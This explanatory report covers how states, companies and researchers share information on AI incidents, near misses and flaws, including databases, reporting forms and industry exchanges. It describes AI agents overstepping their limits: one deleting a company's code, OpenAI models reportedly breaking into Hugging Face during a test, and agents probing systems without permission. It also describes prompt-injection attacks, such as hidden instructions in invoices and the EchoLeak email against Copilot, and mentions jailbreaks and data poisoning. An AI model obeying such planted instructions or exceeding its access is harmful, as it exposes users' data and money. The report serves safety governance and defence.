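# Sharing information on AI incidents, misuse and emerging risks between states, companies and others

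## What is shared, who shares it and why companies hold back

Sharing information on AI incidents means telling those who can act on it about harms that AI systems have caused or nearly caused, and about newly found weaknesses in these systems. The parties include AI developers, the businesses and people who use their systems, researchers, regulators and foreign governments. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have had channels for sharing such information for decades. The channels for AI are new, and people still disagree about what form they should take and even which terms to use.

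Arrangements for sharing information on AI incidents are needed because developers often hold information that others need. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, mention an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. In such a case, the customer can see that the code is gone, but the developer usually holds the record of the steps the system took, complaints from other customers, and perhaps the results of a test months earlier in which something similar happened. Rival developers whose systems have the same kind of access would want to know about the incident before their own customers lose anything, as would businesses about to grant such access. Most of them have no way to find out unless the developer tells them.

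### Incidents, hazards, near misses, flaws and misuse

The vocabulary of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, is a common starting point. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) describes an *AI incident* as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An *AI hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A *flaw* is a weakness in a system that could lead to an incident, whether or not anyone has exploited it. *Misuse* is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm.

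Suppose a company sells an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) that pays invoices for pharmacies. The company's testers discover a flaw: the agent sometimes follows instructions hidden in an invoice. The company creates a hazard when it deploys the agent in 400 pharmacies without fixing the flaw. The agent then prepares to send $60,000 to a stranger's account, but a bank clerk finds the transfer odd and stops it, which makes this a near miss. The next such transfer goes through and the pharmacy loses its money, which is an incident. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write a thousand convincing false invoices, that is misuse. It is also an incident if a pharmacy pays one of them, because the OECD's definition includes harm from intentional misuse.

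The definitions differ on how to classify the stopped transfer. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. Wei and Heim count them as incidents, and keep "hazard" for a dangerous condition or capability within the system. They add the term "situation" for a hazard in an environment where it could do harm, such as the agent once it is at work in the pharmacies. They separate conditions from events because testers can find a flaw before anything has happened, while an incident appears only once the system is in use, often to a user who knows nothing about how it works. A reporting channel built for one of these groups may therefore never receive reports from the other.

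*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions now in use and finds that they differ on whether harm must have occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts events that nearly caused harm. The EU's reporting duty mainly covers harm that has occurred, while California's also covers some events that precede harm. The paper leaves open how to count incidents. If the same flaw empties the accounts of forty pharmacies, one database might record one incident and another forty, which would make comparing their totals meaningless.

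### Sharing, reporting, notification and disclosure

In its May 2026 brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the Frontier Model Forum tries to distinguish between "sharing", "reporting" and "disclosure", which people often use interchangeably. The Forum is an industry association whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

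The brief defines *information sharing* as a continuing, generally voluntary exchange of safety-relevant knowledge that runs in several directions and does not depend on a particular event. *Incident reporting* is a one-way, formal notice to a designated authority, usually because a law or an agreement requires it. It is triggered when an event meets defined criteria, called the *reporting threshold*. The brief also distinguishes incident response, which is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, and notes that receiving reports does not give an authority the staff to act on them.

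Two other acts matter to people outside the industry and its regulators. *Notification* means telling the affected party about an incident, and *public disclosure* means publishing an account of it. Wei and Heim put both under "disclosure", but a company can easily do one without the other. The company with the invoice agent might share the hidden-text trick with other developers, file a report with a regulator and publish nothing. The pharmacy that lost its money would then not know why unless somebody notified it.

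The Forum wants companies to share near misses and other early warnings mainly on a voluntary basis, and warns that they will share less if taking part exposes them to reporting duties. Its members would have to file many of the compulsory reports, so they have an interest in keeping those duties narrow. But Wei and Heim also find that near-miss systems in other industries tend to be voluntary, and that the literature agrees that people who report their own near misses should not be punished. Sidhu and colleagues, however, cite work by Dixon and Frase for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which argues for compulsory reporting of near misses and all incidents, whatever their severity. One argument for reporting so broadly is that harms that look trivial individually can be severe in aggregate, but it would also mean many more reports to write and read.

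### The questions to ask of any channel

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pesticides and rail, and identified seven dimensions along which reporting systems differ. Each dimension can be applied to any channel, whether a statute or an informal arrangement between companies.

| Dimension | Options | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from past events; holding someone accountable | What is the channel for? |
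| Actors | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | Who tells whom? |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | What kind of event counts? |
| Level of risk materialisation | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm | How close to harm must it come before it triggers a report? |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory | Who enforces it, and how? |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Who may know the reporter's identity? |
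| Actions after the report | Sharing with trusted parties, disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Who may see the information, and what follows? |

Proposals for AI incident reporting often skip several of these dimensions. Wei and Heim reviewed 30 articles and reports on the subject and found that only three covered all seven dimensions and 21 did not discuss anonymity.

The policy goal of a reporting channel largely determines how it should be designed. A channel meant for learning needs candour, which people give more readily if they won't be punished for what they report, while one meant for accountability has to identify those responsible and impose consequences. Wei and Heim find that systems serving both goals are rare, because an engineer or a company is unlikely to report a mistake to the agency that can fine them for it. They suggest that governments may need separate channels.

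Accountability can work, though. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari (2023) of US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. The laws reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because they deterred careless practice. The study also shows that the effect depends on which breaches the law covers. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

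A cloud provider, a partner company or a small firm that has built its product on someone else's model may be the one that knows about an AI incident. Sidhu and colleagues point out that no single actor can see all the signs. Automated monitoring is not enough. In a study they cite of generative AI cloud services, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. People rarely report problems to the state first. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim quote, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency.

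Any working channel also needs rules on how soon a report is due and what it must contain. An early deadline limits the contents, because a few days leave no time to establish a cause. The Frontier Model Forum warns that timelines which assume a finished analysis will produce premature and unreliable reports. For severe incidents, Wei and Heim favour requiring a short first notice that the company amends as it investigates. There is no agreement on how much the first notice should include about causes. Sidhu and colleagues trace this to a more basic disagreement over whether a report should explain an incident or only flag it for someone else to investigate.

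### Why companies hold back

A company that reports an incident takes a risk, because the report may become evidence in a lawsuit, frighten customers or reveal to competitors something about how the system works. Most of the benefit goes to others, who can fix the same flaw before it harms them. Wei and Heim find that individuals and companies in other industries commonly name legal uncertainty and fear of liability among their main reasons for not reporting.

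That fear can affect what firms record and keep long before anyone decides whether to report. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, describes how firms and their insurers turn to lawyers sooner than to safety engineers, and suppress forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The evidence for this comes from cyber insurance, but the paper says there is no reason to expect AI to be different. Wei and Heim add that firms that expect litigation may deliberately keep fewer records, which would leave them with less to share.

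An example with invented figures illustrates the incentives. Five developers each discover one flaw a year, and each flaw is also present in the other four companies' systems. A company that shares its discovery loses $3 million: $1.5 million in added legal exposure, $1 million in reputational damage and $0.5 million in lost advantage over its rivals. The other four companies each avoid a $2 million loss, for a total saving of $8 million. The table shows the result for a single company, in millions of dollars.

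| | The other four share | The other four stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| The company shares | 8 − 3 = 5 | −3 |
| The company stays silent | 8 | 0 |

The company is $3 million better off if it stays silent, whatever the others do. If all five companies reason this way, none of them gains anything, although each would have gained $5 million if they had all shared. The table leaves out losses to customers and bystanders. These losses make silence worse for society, but they don't change the company's calculation unless a court or regulator makes it pay for them.

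Confidentiality, under which only a trusted recipient knows who reported, would save the company the $1 million in reputational damage, but sharing would still cost it $2 million. Immunity, often called a *safe harbour*, stops others from using the report against the reporter and would remove the $1.5 million in legal exposure. With both, the cost would fall to $0.5 million. The company would still lose by sharing, but a modest benefit in return would be enough to make it worthwhile. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a similar arrangement, in which a government-run database accepts voluntary, anonymised reports and gives the industry analyses of trends and bulletins on best practice. There is some evidence that protection makes people more willing to report. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the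 law shielded their reports from discovery in court.

Penalties raise the cost of staying silent, the other row of the table. If the authorities find out about one concealed flaw in ten, the fine must exceed $30 million before silence costs a company more than reporting. With confidentiality and immunity in place, a fine above $5 million is enough, so the measures work better together. But fining companies for concealing flaws they know about also gives them a reason not to look for flaws.

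A group of companies can try to manage without the state by excluding members that contribute nothing. A silent company would then lose the $8 million it receives from the others. But the others can't easily tell whether a silent member is hiding flaws or has found none.

Real amounts will vary, and the example leaves out some considerations. A company may gain customers when a rival has problems, which makes silence even more attractive. But it may also suffer if one firm's accident turns the public against the whole industry, which makes sharing more attractive.

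### How aviation and cybersecurity deal with the problem

The usual model for voluntary reporting is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected reports from people who work in US aviation since 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines, chose the space agency NASA to run the system because NASA does not regulate them. NASA removes identifying details, and with certain exceptions the FAA cannot use a report to punish anyone, so people risk little by reporting. The FAA also involved the industry early in the design. By 2023 the system had received more than two million reports, and Wei and Heim credit it with revealing information that was not available from any other source.

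Much of the value of sharing incident information comes from near misses, because they are much more common than accidents. Wei and Heim quote an estimate from healthcare of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI.

AI developers probably could not simply copy the aviation scheme, since even railways failed to. The US rail regulator set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim see further obstacles in AI. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to reveal technical details that others would need to learn from an incident. Harms from a general-purpose system turn up in many sectors. The AI industry has almost no labour unions, which help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary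 programmes. A close relationship between regulator and industry served aviation well, but in AI it might allow companies to capture their regulator. Anonymity is probably also harder to protect in AI, because removing a developer's name from a report may not hide its identity when there are only half a dozen developers, rather than many thousands as there are with pilots.

Cybersecurity relies more on exchange among firms. Companies in one sector, such as banking, warn each other about attacks through an *information sharing and analysis centre*, or ISAC. Members face the same attackers, and a bank that reports an attack is mostly describing what a criminal did to it. This approach carries over fairly well to AI when outsiders try to steal a model or trick it into ignoring its safeguards, but badly when the company's own product did the harm, because reporting it is then close to admitting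 fault.

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, an outside researcher who finds a flaw in software tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. The prospect of publication gives the maker a reason to hurry, and the delay keeps the details from attackers. AI strains this arrangement in two ways. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on releasing AI models with dangerous capabilities, argues that as AI drives the cost of searching for flaws towards zero, attackers will find them with or without disclosure. If so, a long delay protects fewer people than it used to. When the flaw is in an AI model, there may also be no complete repair to wait for. A software maker can often fix a flaw with a patch, but a model's harmful behaviour is probabilistic, and Wei and Heim note that developers cannot remove it as easily from the model itself.

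## Public databases of AI incidents

Editors compile public incident databases, which anyone can read, mostly from news stories, court filings and other published documents. They can therefore record an incident even when the company involved has an incentive to stay silent, but only if somebody has already made the incident public.

### The AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, began the work that became the AI Incident Database in late 2018. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls that companies were repeating the same mistakes because AI had no common record of failures like the one in aviation. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, helped him start, and the database opened to the public in 2020. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, now runs it. According to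 the database's *About* page, the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the UL Research Institutes, provides substantial support, including software engineers. The Collaborative also asks the public for donations.

Anyone may submit a report, anonymously or by name, and the site encourages people to submit when in doubt. In practice, the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, does most of the work. The site credits him with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 for anonymous contributors and 93 for the next named contributor. It lists only Atherton and McGregor as incident editors.

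The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors five questions to settle before they record a report as an incident: whether there was a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system (even if the exact model is unknown), whether the system helped cause the harm, whether there was actual harm or a credible near miss, and whether at least one source supports the essentials. The test for causation is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If a company collects employees' data for an AI project and then exposes it through ordinary poor security, the event falls outside the database, because AI was only the reason for collecting the data.

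A near miss counts as an incident only if something outside the system prevented the harm. The earlier invoice agent example counts because a bank clerk stopped the $60,000 transfer. If the agent's own safeguard had blocked it, editors would usually leave the event out. The database is therefore of little use to a developer who wants to know which safeguards have worked.

Editors use the term *issues* for hazards and flaws that have not yet led to a qualifying event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes how such reports had piled up in the review queue. The reports did not meet the criteria for incidents but still helped people understand where AI could do harm. Laboratory demonstrations of attacks are usually issues, as are statistical studies that identify no particular event.

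One incident can have several reports. If a newspaper describes a robotaxi blocking an ambulance and a regulator later issues a notice about its investigation, editors file both under the same incident because they concern the same event. When a separate event involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm, editors may record it as a *variant* of the first.

These rules partly settle how to count 40 pharmacies that lose money through one flaw, but the total still depends on editors' judgement. If one thief robbed them all in a single campaign, editors could record one incident. If the thefts were independent, editors might record one incident and 39 variants, or create separate incidents where the differences would matter to someone searching the database.

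For each incident, an editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters. The editor also tags the alleged developer, the deployer (whoever put the system to use), the harmed or nearly harmed parties and the system itself. The editor pairs a specific tag such as "ChatGPT" with a broader one such as "chatbots" so researchers can find comparable cases. Titles often contain "reportedly" or "allegedly" because the editors record what published sources claim and do not verify every claim themselves. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, they may remove the incident.

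The AI Incident Database held over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports in 2024 (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, 2024). By 13 October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, 2026).

### The OECD's monitor and other trackers

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which opened in 2023, uses software to collect incidents and hazards from the news. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity, supports it. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the data come from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same event. An AI system picks out the events that appear to be AI incidents or hazards. The OECD then sorts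 them by criteria such as industry, country, severity, type of harm and the people affected.

The monitor uses the OECD's definitions, under which the stopped pharmacy payment is only a hazard, so the two collections could describe the same event accurately and still report different numbers of incidents. The monitor's software can scan far more news than the AI Incident Database's two editors can read, but the monitor relies on established international news outlets, so an event that appears only in a court filing can enter the database and not the monitor. Comparisons of the monitor's figures over time also need care, because it used a different method before November 2024, which the OECD's *Event Registry data* describes.

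The OECD has also tried to get governments and others to record the same facts about each incident. Its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) is a template with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The OECD started with 88 criteria, drawn from the AI Incident Database, its own monitor, its system for classifying AI and its portal for product recalls. It then shortened the list based on relevance, frequency and comments from policymakers and experts. The mandatory criteria include a description of the incident. Others cover the AI model, its task and how autonomously it worked, according to *OECD publishes paper on AI incident reporting*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. People from the organisation that built or deployed the system can add what they did to stop the harm or prevent a repeat.

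Countries may adopt the framework and adapt it to their own laws. Common fields would make reports from different countries easier to combine, but the framework does not require anyone to fill them in. McGregor credits the framework with prompting work on incident standards at two standards bodies, ETSI in Europe and the International Organization for Standardization.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) accepts reports of incidents, hazards and flaws in any system. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems and found that AIAAIC's form has ten fields, nine of them compulsory. The AI Incident Database's form has 19 fields, seven of them compulsory, and allows anonymous reports, which AIAAIC's does not. AIAAIC and the OECD have each developed their own taxonomy of harms, so a researcher who wants to combine their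 collections with the AI Incident Database must first translate between the categories.

The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's records by cause and type of risk. Simon Mylius and Jamie Bernardi, who developed the method, argue in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (AI Incident Database, 2024) that automation could handle a sharp rise in reports and reclassify old incidents whenever a taxonomy changes. The tracker does not gather incidents of its own, so it shares any gaps in the database, and a trend that appears in both has not been confirmed independently.

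### One crash in two databases

In October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise struck a pedestrian in California and dragged them 20 feet. The AI Incident Database lists the crash as incident 726. The crash also fell under California's rules for companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads, which require them to report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and to report each year how many miles their vehicles have driven. Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database with the DMV's collection of reports, and the two differ greatly in how they treat such a crash.

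| | AI Incident Database | California DMV |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the information | Journalists and other published sources, through whoever submits their reports | The company |
| What triggers an entry | Published evidence of harm or a near miss | Any collision |
| What the entry looks like | A short summary with tags and links to reports | A standard collision report |
| Penalty for not reporting | None | Yes |
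| Autonomous vehicle events per month, 2019 to early 2025 | 0 to 4 | Up to 22 |
| Miles driven | Not recorded | Reported every year |

News reports explain that the Cruise crash mattered because it led the company to leave the market. The DMV's monthly total counts it the same as a minor collision. But only the DMV's figures include the minor collisions that journalists ignore, and only they let anyone calculate the vehicles' crash rate per mile.

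### What a rising count can show

The number of incidents in the AI Incident Database grew by more than half between the 2024 and 2025 counts. Abraham and colleagues point out that a count depends on how likely each use of a system is to cause harm, how much people use it, and how likely people are to notice and report the harm. The increase therefore does not mean that AI became more dangerous by the same amount.

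A rise in recorded incidents can have several causes. In an invented example, people use a tool a million times in a year, it does harm once in every 10,000 uses, and the press covers one harm in ten. A database built from press reports would then record ten of the 100 harms. If it records 20 the next year, people may have used the tool twice as much, the tool may have done harm at twice the rate, or the press may have covered twice the share of harms. Use may also have quadrupled while the rate of harm halved, in which case the number of harms doubled even though each use was safer.

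The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share would also fall if journalists simply wrote more about new products and investment. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups the monitor's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and finds that some are taking up a growing share of coverage and others a shrinking one, though the harm itself may not follow the same trends.

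Epidemiologists have a similar problem, because case numbers rise when more people get tested and reports arrive late. During the Covid-19 pandemic governments had to act on such figures anyway, and often did so by deciding which phase an outbreak had reached. Abraham and colleagues propose the same for AI incidents. Their six phases are:

1. no recorded occurrence
2. rare occurrence
3. rapid expansion without effective controls
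4. endemic and unmitigated, meaning that harm has settled at a high level
5. endemic and mitigated
6. rare and mitigated.

Officials could merely keep watch on a rare type of incident, for example, and send investigators when it starts to expand rapidly.

To find the phase, the researchers first estimate how long incidents take to be reported and move them back to when they probably happened. They then adjust for how much people use the technology and, where necessary, for swings in public attention, which they measure with Google search data. Finally, they use statistical methods to look for lasting changes in what remains, and apply rules that assign a phase based on the level of risk and whether it is rising.

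The researchers tested the approach on 75 autonomous vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, using the DMV's collision reports as the best available record of actual collisions. The two series hardly moved together (the correlation was 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match), and allowing for late news coverage did not help much. When the researchers assigned phases to each series separately, the phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. This gave a score of 0.06 on a standard measure of agreement, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For these vehicles, the database's counts were almost useless as a guide to the pattern of collisions.

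The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat between December 2020 and November 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues think this suggests that growth in driving explains the number of incidents, rather than rising danger. But the fall was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the vehicles became safer.

The paper proposes that experts decide on the phase, using the statistics as one input. To demonstrate this, the researchers read the reports behind the incidents and picked out three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its exit in 2023. The demonstration shows that the reports contain useful information that is lost in the counts. It is less convincing as a test of expert judgement, because the researchers already knew the history of the industry. They also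 assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, which is part of what the data should be used to find out. They acknowledge that the exercise identified changes in how many vehicles were on the road, not in how dangerous each one was.

Their second case was deepfakes (synthetic images, video or audio that imitate real people), for which no official record exists. The 296 incidents surged in 2023, but the adjusted series rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. This result held when the researchers changed their model's settings, but it depends on a rough measure of use, the number of "stars" that programmers gave to eight deepfake projects on the software site GitHub. The researchers also used judgement in choosing between two labels for the period since 2022, from which an official could draw opposite conclusions. Their full set of rules gave "endemic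 and mitigated", but they chose "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure had reduced the risk at a structural level.

People outside the field already treat the database's analyses as measurements. In early 2026 Atherton wrote on the database's blog that deepfake fraud had become a default business model. Four days later a headline in *The Guardian* attributed the finding to a "study". Abraham and colleagues cite this as a reason to make such claims more carefully.

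### What investigators of an agent's failure need

Even a complete count of incidents would not explain why an AI agent did something harmful. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes three kinds of cause. *System factors* come from how the developer trained and built the agent, such as bad training data or a missing filter. *Contextual factors* come from the task and its surroundings, such as a web page containing hidden instructions. *Cognitive errors* are visible failures in how the agent handled information, such as overlooking an error message. The term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

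Several causes can contribute to the same incident, and telling them apart requires data that usually only the developer or deployer has.

| Data | What it includes | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, material the agent read, its written reasoning, its outputs and actions, with times | Whether hidden instructions diverted the agent, and at what point |
| System details | Model version, training methods, records of changes and, in severe cases, access to the system itself | Whether a recent update caused the problem, and whether it happens again in a re-run |
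| Tool information | What the agent could use, its permissions, errors, and the state of each tool before and after | Whether a tool failed or the agent had more access than it needed |

Public databases rarely contain logs or details of the AI system involved. Their editors rely on news stories and voluntary reports, while logs may include users' private messages and system details may be trade secrets. As a result, editors can often give only a general cause. The AI Incident Database attributed a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias", which roughly means skewed data. Ezell and colleagues note that fuller information could show whether, for example, the problem came from the instructions given to the people who rated the chatbot's answers during training.

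EchoLeak, a flaw in the office AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how little outsiders can learn from the public record. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. They told Microsoft, which fixed the flaw. The public notices describe what happened, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from them whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a genuine request or had recognised the trick and complied anyway. Without the logs and a record of what Microsoft changed, outsiders also cannot judge whether the fix was adequate. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, EchoLeak would normally count as an issue rather than an incident, because researchers demonstrated the flaw and there was no victim.

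Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include redacted logs, the exact model version and basic facts about the tools, and that developers keep the full logs for investigators who ask. But a developer may have deleted the full logs by the time an agent's harmful act becomes public. Anthropic, for example, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI can arrange for no storage. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days in reporting autonomous vehicle incidents, although the typical delay for recent deepfake incidents was one day. Even complete logs have limits, because an agent's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its decision.

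### Why companies and governments have contributed so little

Eight years after he began, McGregor writes that companies and governments have not built and shared their own collections of incidents as he had hoped.

Like Wei and Heim, McGregor points to companies' fear of liability. That fear is stronger here because a record of AI incidents is by definition a record of harm. He thinks the risk is growing as courts apply product liability law to software. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Companies still collect complaints, bug reports and reports of flaws. McGregor calls these "incident analogues" because they serve some of the same purposes as incident records without describing anything as an incident or a harm.

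McGregor thinks powerful companies will resist government collection of data on harm because it may expose them to lawsuits. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's authority to gather and distribute data on dangerous products remains contested for this reason. By contrast, governments have long collected data on security vulnerabilities, which most people see as good for both companies and the public. The EU and California require some incident reports, but McGregor notes that their laws cover only the most serious cases.

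He recommends that companies have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements in a way that does not add to their liability, and that governments begin with AI security incidents and expand later. Both proposals seem more achievable than full disclosure, but much less information would be shared. A company that follows his advice may make its own product safer while its rivals learn nothing. A government that collects only security incidents would want a report of an agent that a thief tricked into paying a false invoice, but perhaps not of one that paid the wrong person by mistake.

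### FLARE-AI

Outsiders who find a flaw have fewer reasons to keep quiet than the developer, but they may not know whom to tell. Suppose a researcher discovers that the hidden-text trick works on several companies' invoice agents. Each company has its own form, and some have two or three inboxes for different kinds of problem. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors whose models may have the same flaw, so the researcher has to contact every company separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that informing a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

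The reporting forms vary widely in what they cover. In the survey by Longpre and colleagues, they had between seven and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Most did not collect the precise version of the model and how the user had accessed it, although developers need these details to reproduce a problem. Only two covered whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, which affects how urgently a company has to respond.

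FLARE-AI, which the researchers released as a demonstration on 1 July 2026, is meant to replace this with a single form for reporting flaws, hazards and incidents involving any general-purpose AI system. The form first asks whether the problem has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the report, because merely possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and reporters can complete up to 30 to give more detail.

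The software then produces a report in a standard machine-readable format. It suggests recipients based on the models the reporter named: developers, public databases and security bodies such as the CERT Coordination Center, which helps software makers deal with vulnerabilities that affect several of them. The reporter chooses who receives the report, or can download it and send it themselves. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default. This reduces the risk that an attacker could steal a central store of unfixed flaws, although each additional recipient adds to the risk of a leak.

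At its release, the FLARE-AI site could prepare a report and list the organisations that ought to see it, but only a few had agreed to receive reports directly. Zhu and colleagues say they are working to connect the rest. The designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and asked security researchers to file reports on real flaws they had found. These trials helped to improve the form, but nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws or developers to fix them faster. FLARE-AI does not prepare the reports that regulators require. A developer that receives a report through it can still ignore the report, or fix the flaw without telling anyone what it found in its own logs.

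## Exchange among companies: the Frontier Model Forum and the SAFE proposal

Companies can also tell each other about flaws and incidents directly. Engineers at another developer can then reproduce a flaw and change their own model, and they can discuss details that would help attackers if published. The Frontier Model Forum has run such an exchange among six large companies since March 2025. A different group of companies proposed a second one, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), in August 2026.

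### The Forum's agreement

When the Forum launched in July 2023, its founders asked it to create secure channels for sharing safety information. The Forum's staff later spent about a year working with the member firms' experts and lawyers to determine what the firms could share and what legal protection they needed. All the members then signed a voluntary agreement. The Forum piloted it among its six members, which do not include other major developers such as xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek.

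The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information that members can share:

- *Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws* include jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from.
- *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who might be responsible, how they operate and the technical traces they leave.
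- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

A company can share a flaw before it has harmed anyone, so the Forum's agreement covers much that never reaches a public database. But the Forum aims to manage risks to national security and public safety, especially from advanced cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Much of what the AI Incident Database records, such as deepfake fraud or a chatbot's offensive remarks, therefore falls outside the agreement.

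The agreement also limits what recipients can do with the information. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security, including testing models, detecting threats and planning for incidents. A company could use a rival's collection of jailbreaks to train its own model to resist them, for example, but not to make a more attractive product. This should make companies less afraid of losing their advantage over rivals.

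The Forum has revealed much less about how the exchange works day to day. It says it has built legal and technical infrastructure for confidential sharing, but its announcement, later progress update and brief do not explain how a company submits an item, whether anyone checks it, or how quickly it reaches the other members. They also do not explain who inside a receiving company may see the item, or whether that company may warn a customer or contractor with the same problem. The only clear limit is that the Forum restricted sharing to member firms.

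Governments therefore receive nothing automatically. A member can choose to brief a government agency, and the Forum is exploring how to share information with governments. It also plans to let companies outside the Forum take part, starting with other frontier developers. Researchers, smaller companies and the public receive only what the Forum decides to release.

### What is known about its use

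The closest thing to a documented exchange took place while the Forum was preparing the agreement. As an experiment, it arranged briefings for researchers at other member firms on Anthropic's publications about several jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on people who misused its models. This shows that the Forum can put the right people in touch. But the announcement gives no dates, and it is unclear whether the researchers learned anything they could not have read for themselves or fixed any flaws as a result.

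The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling dual-use prompts, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It considers some of its material too sensitive to publish. The May brief adds that the sharing had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member firms.

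Outsiders cannot judge how well the agreement works. The Forum's accounts contain no count of the items shared and no example of a flaw that one company found and another then fixed. Members could be sharing five minor jailbreaks a year or fifty serious ones. The Forum has good reason to keep the flaws themselves secret, because a collection of working jailbreaks would be useful to attackers. But it could publish the number of items in each category, how long they typically took to reach other members and how often a recipient changed something as a result, without helping attackers much.

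### The SAFE proposal

SAFE came out of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that develops and shares open tools for AI security. Nvidia announced the coalition on 27 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, now runs the alliance.

On 4 August the foundation published a draft of SAFE and asked for comments. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting, and one of them had recently been the victim of the kind of incident that SAFE would cover. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents NASA's aviation reporting system as the model.

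The draft describes the events that members would have to report more precisely than the Forum's categories do. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, a member would report an incident if an AI system

- accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation,
- breaches confidential information, or
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so.

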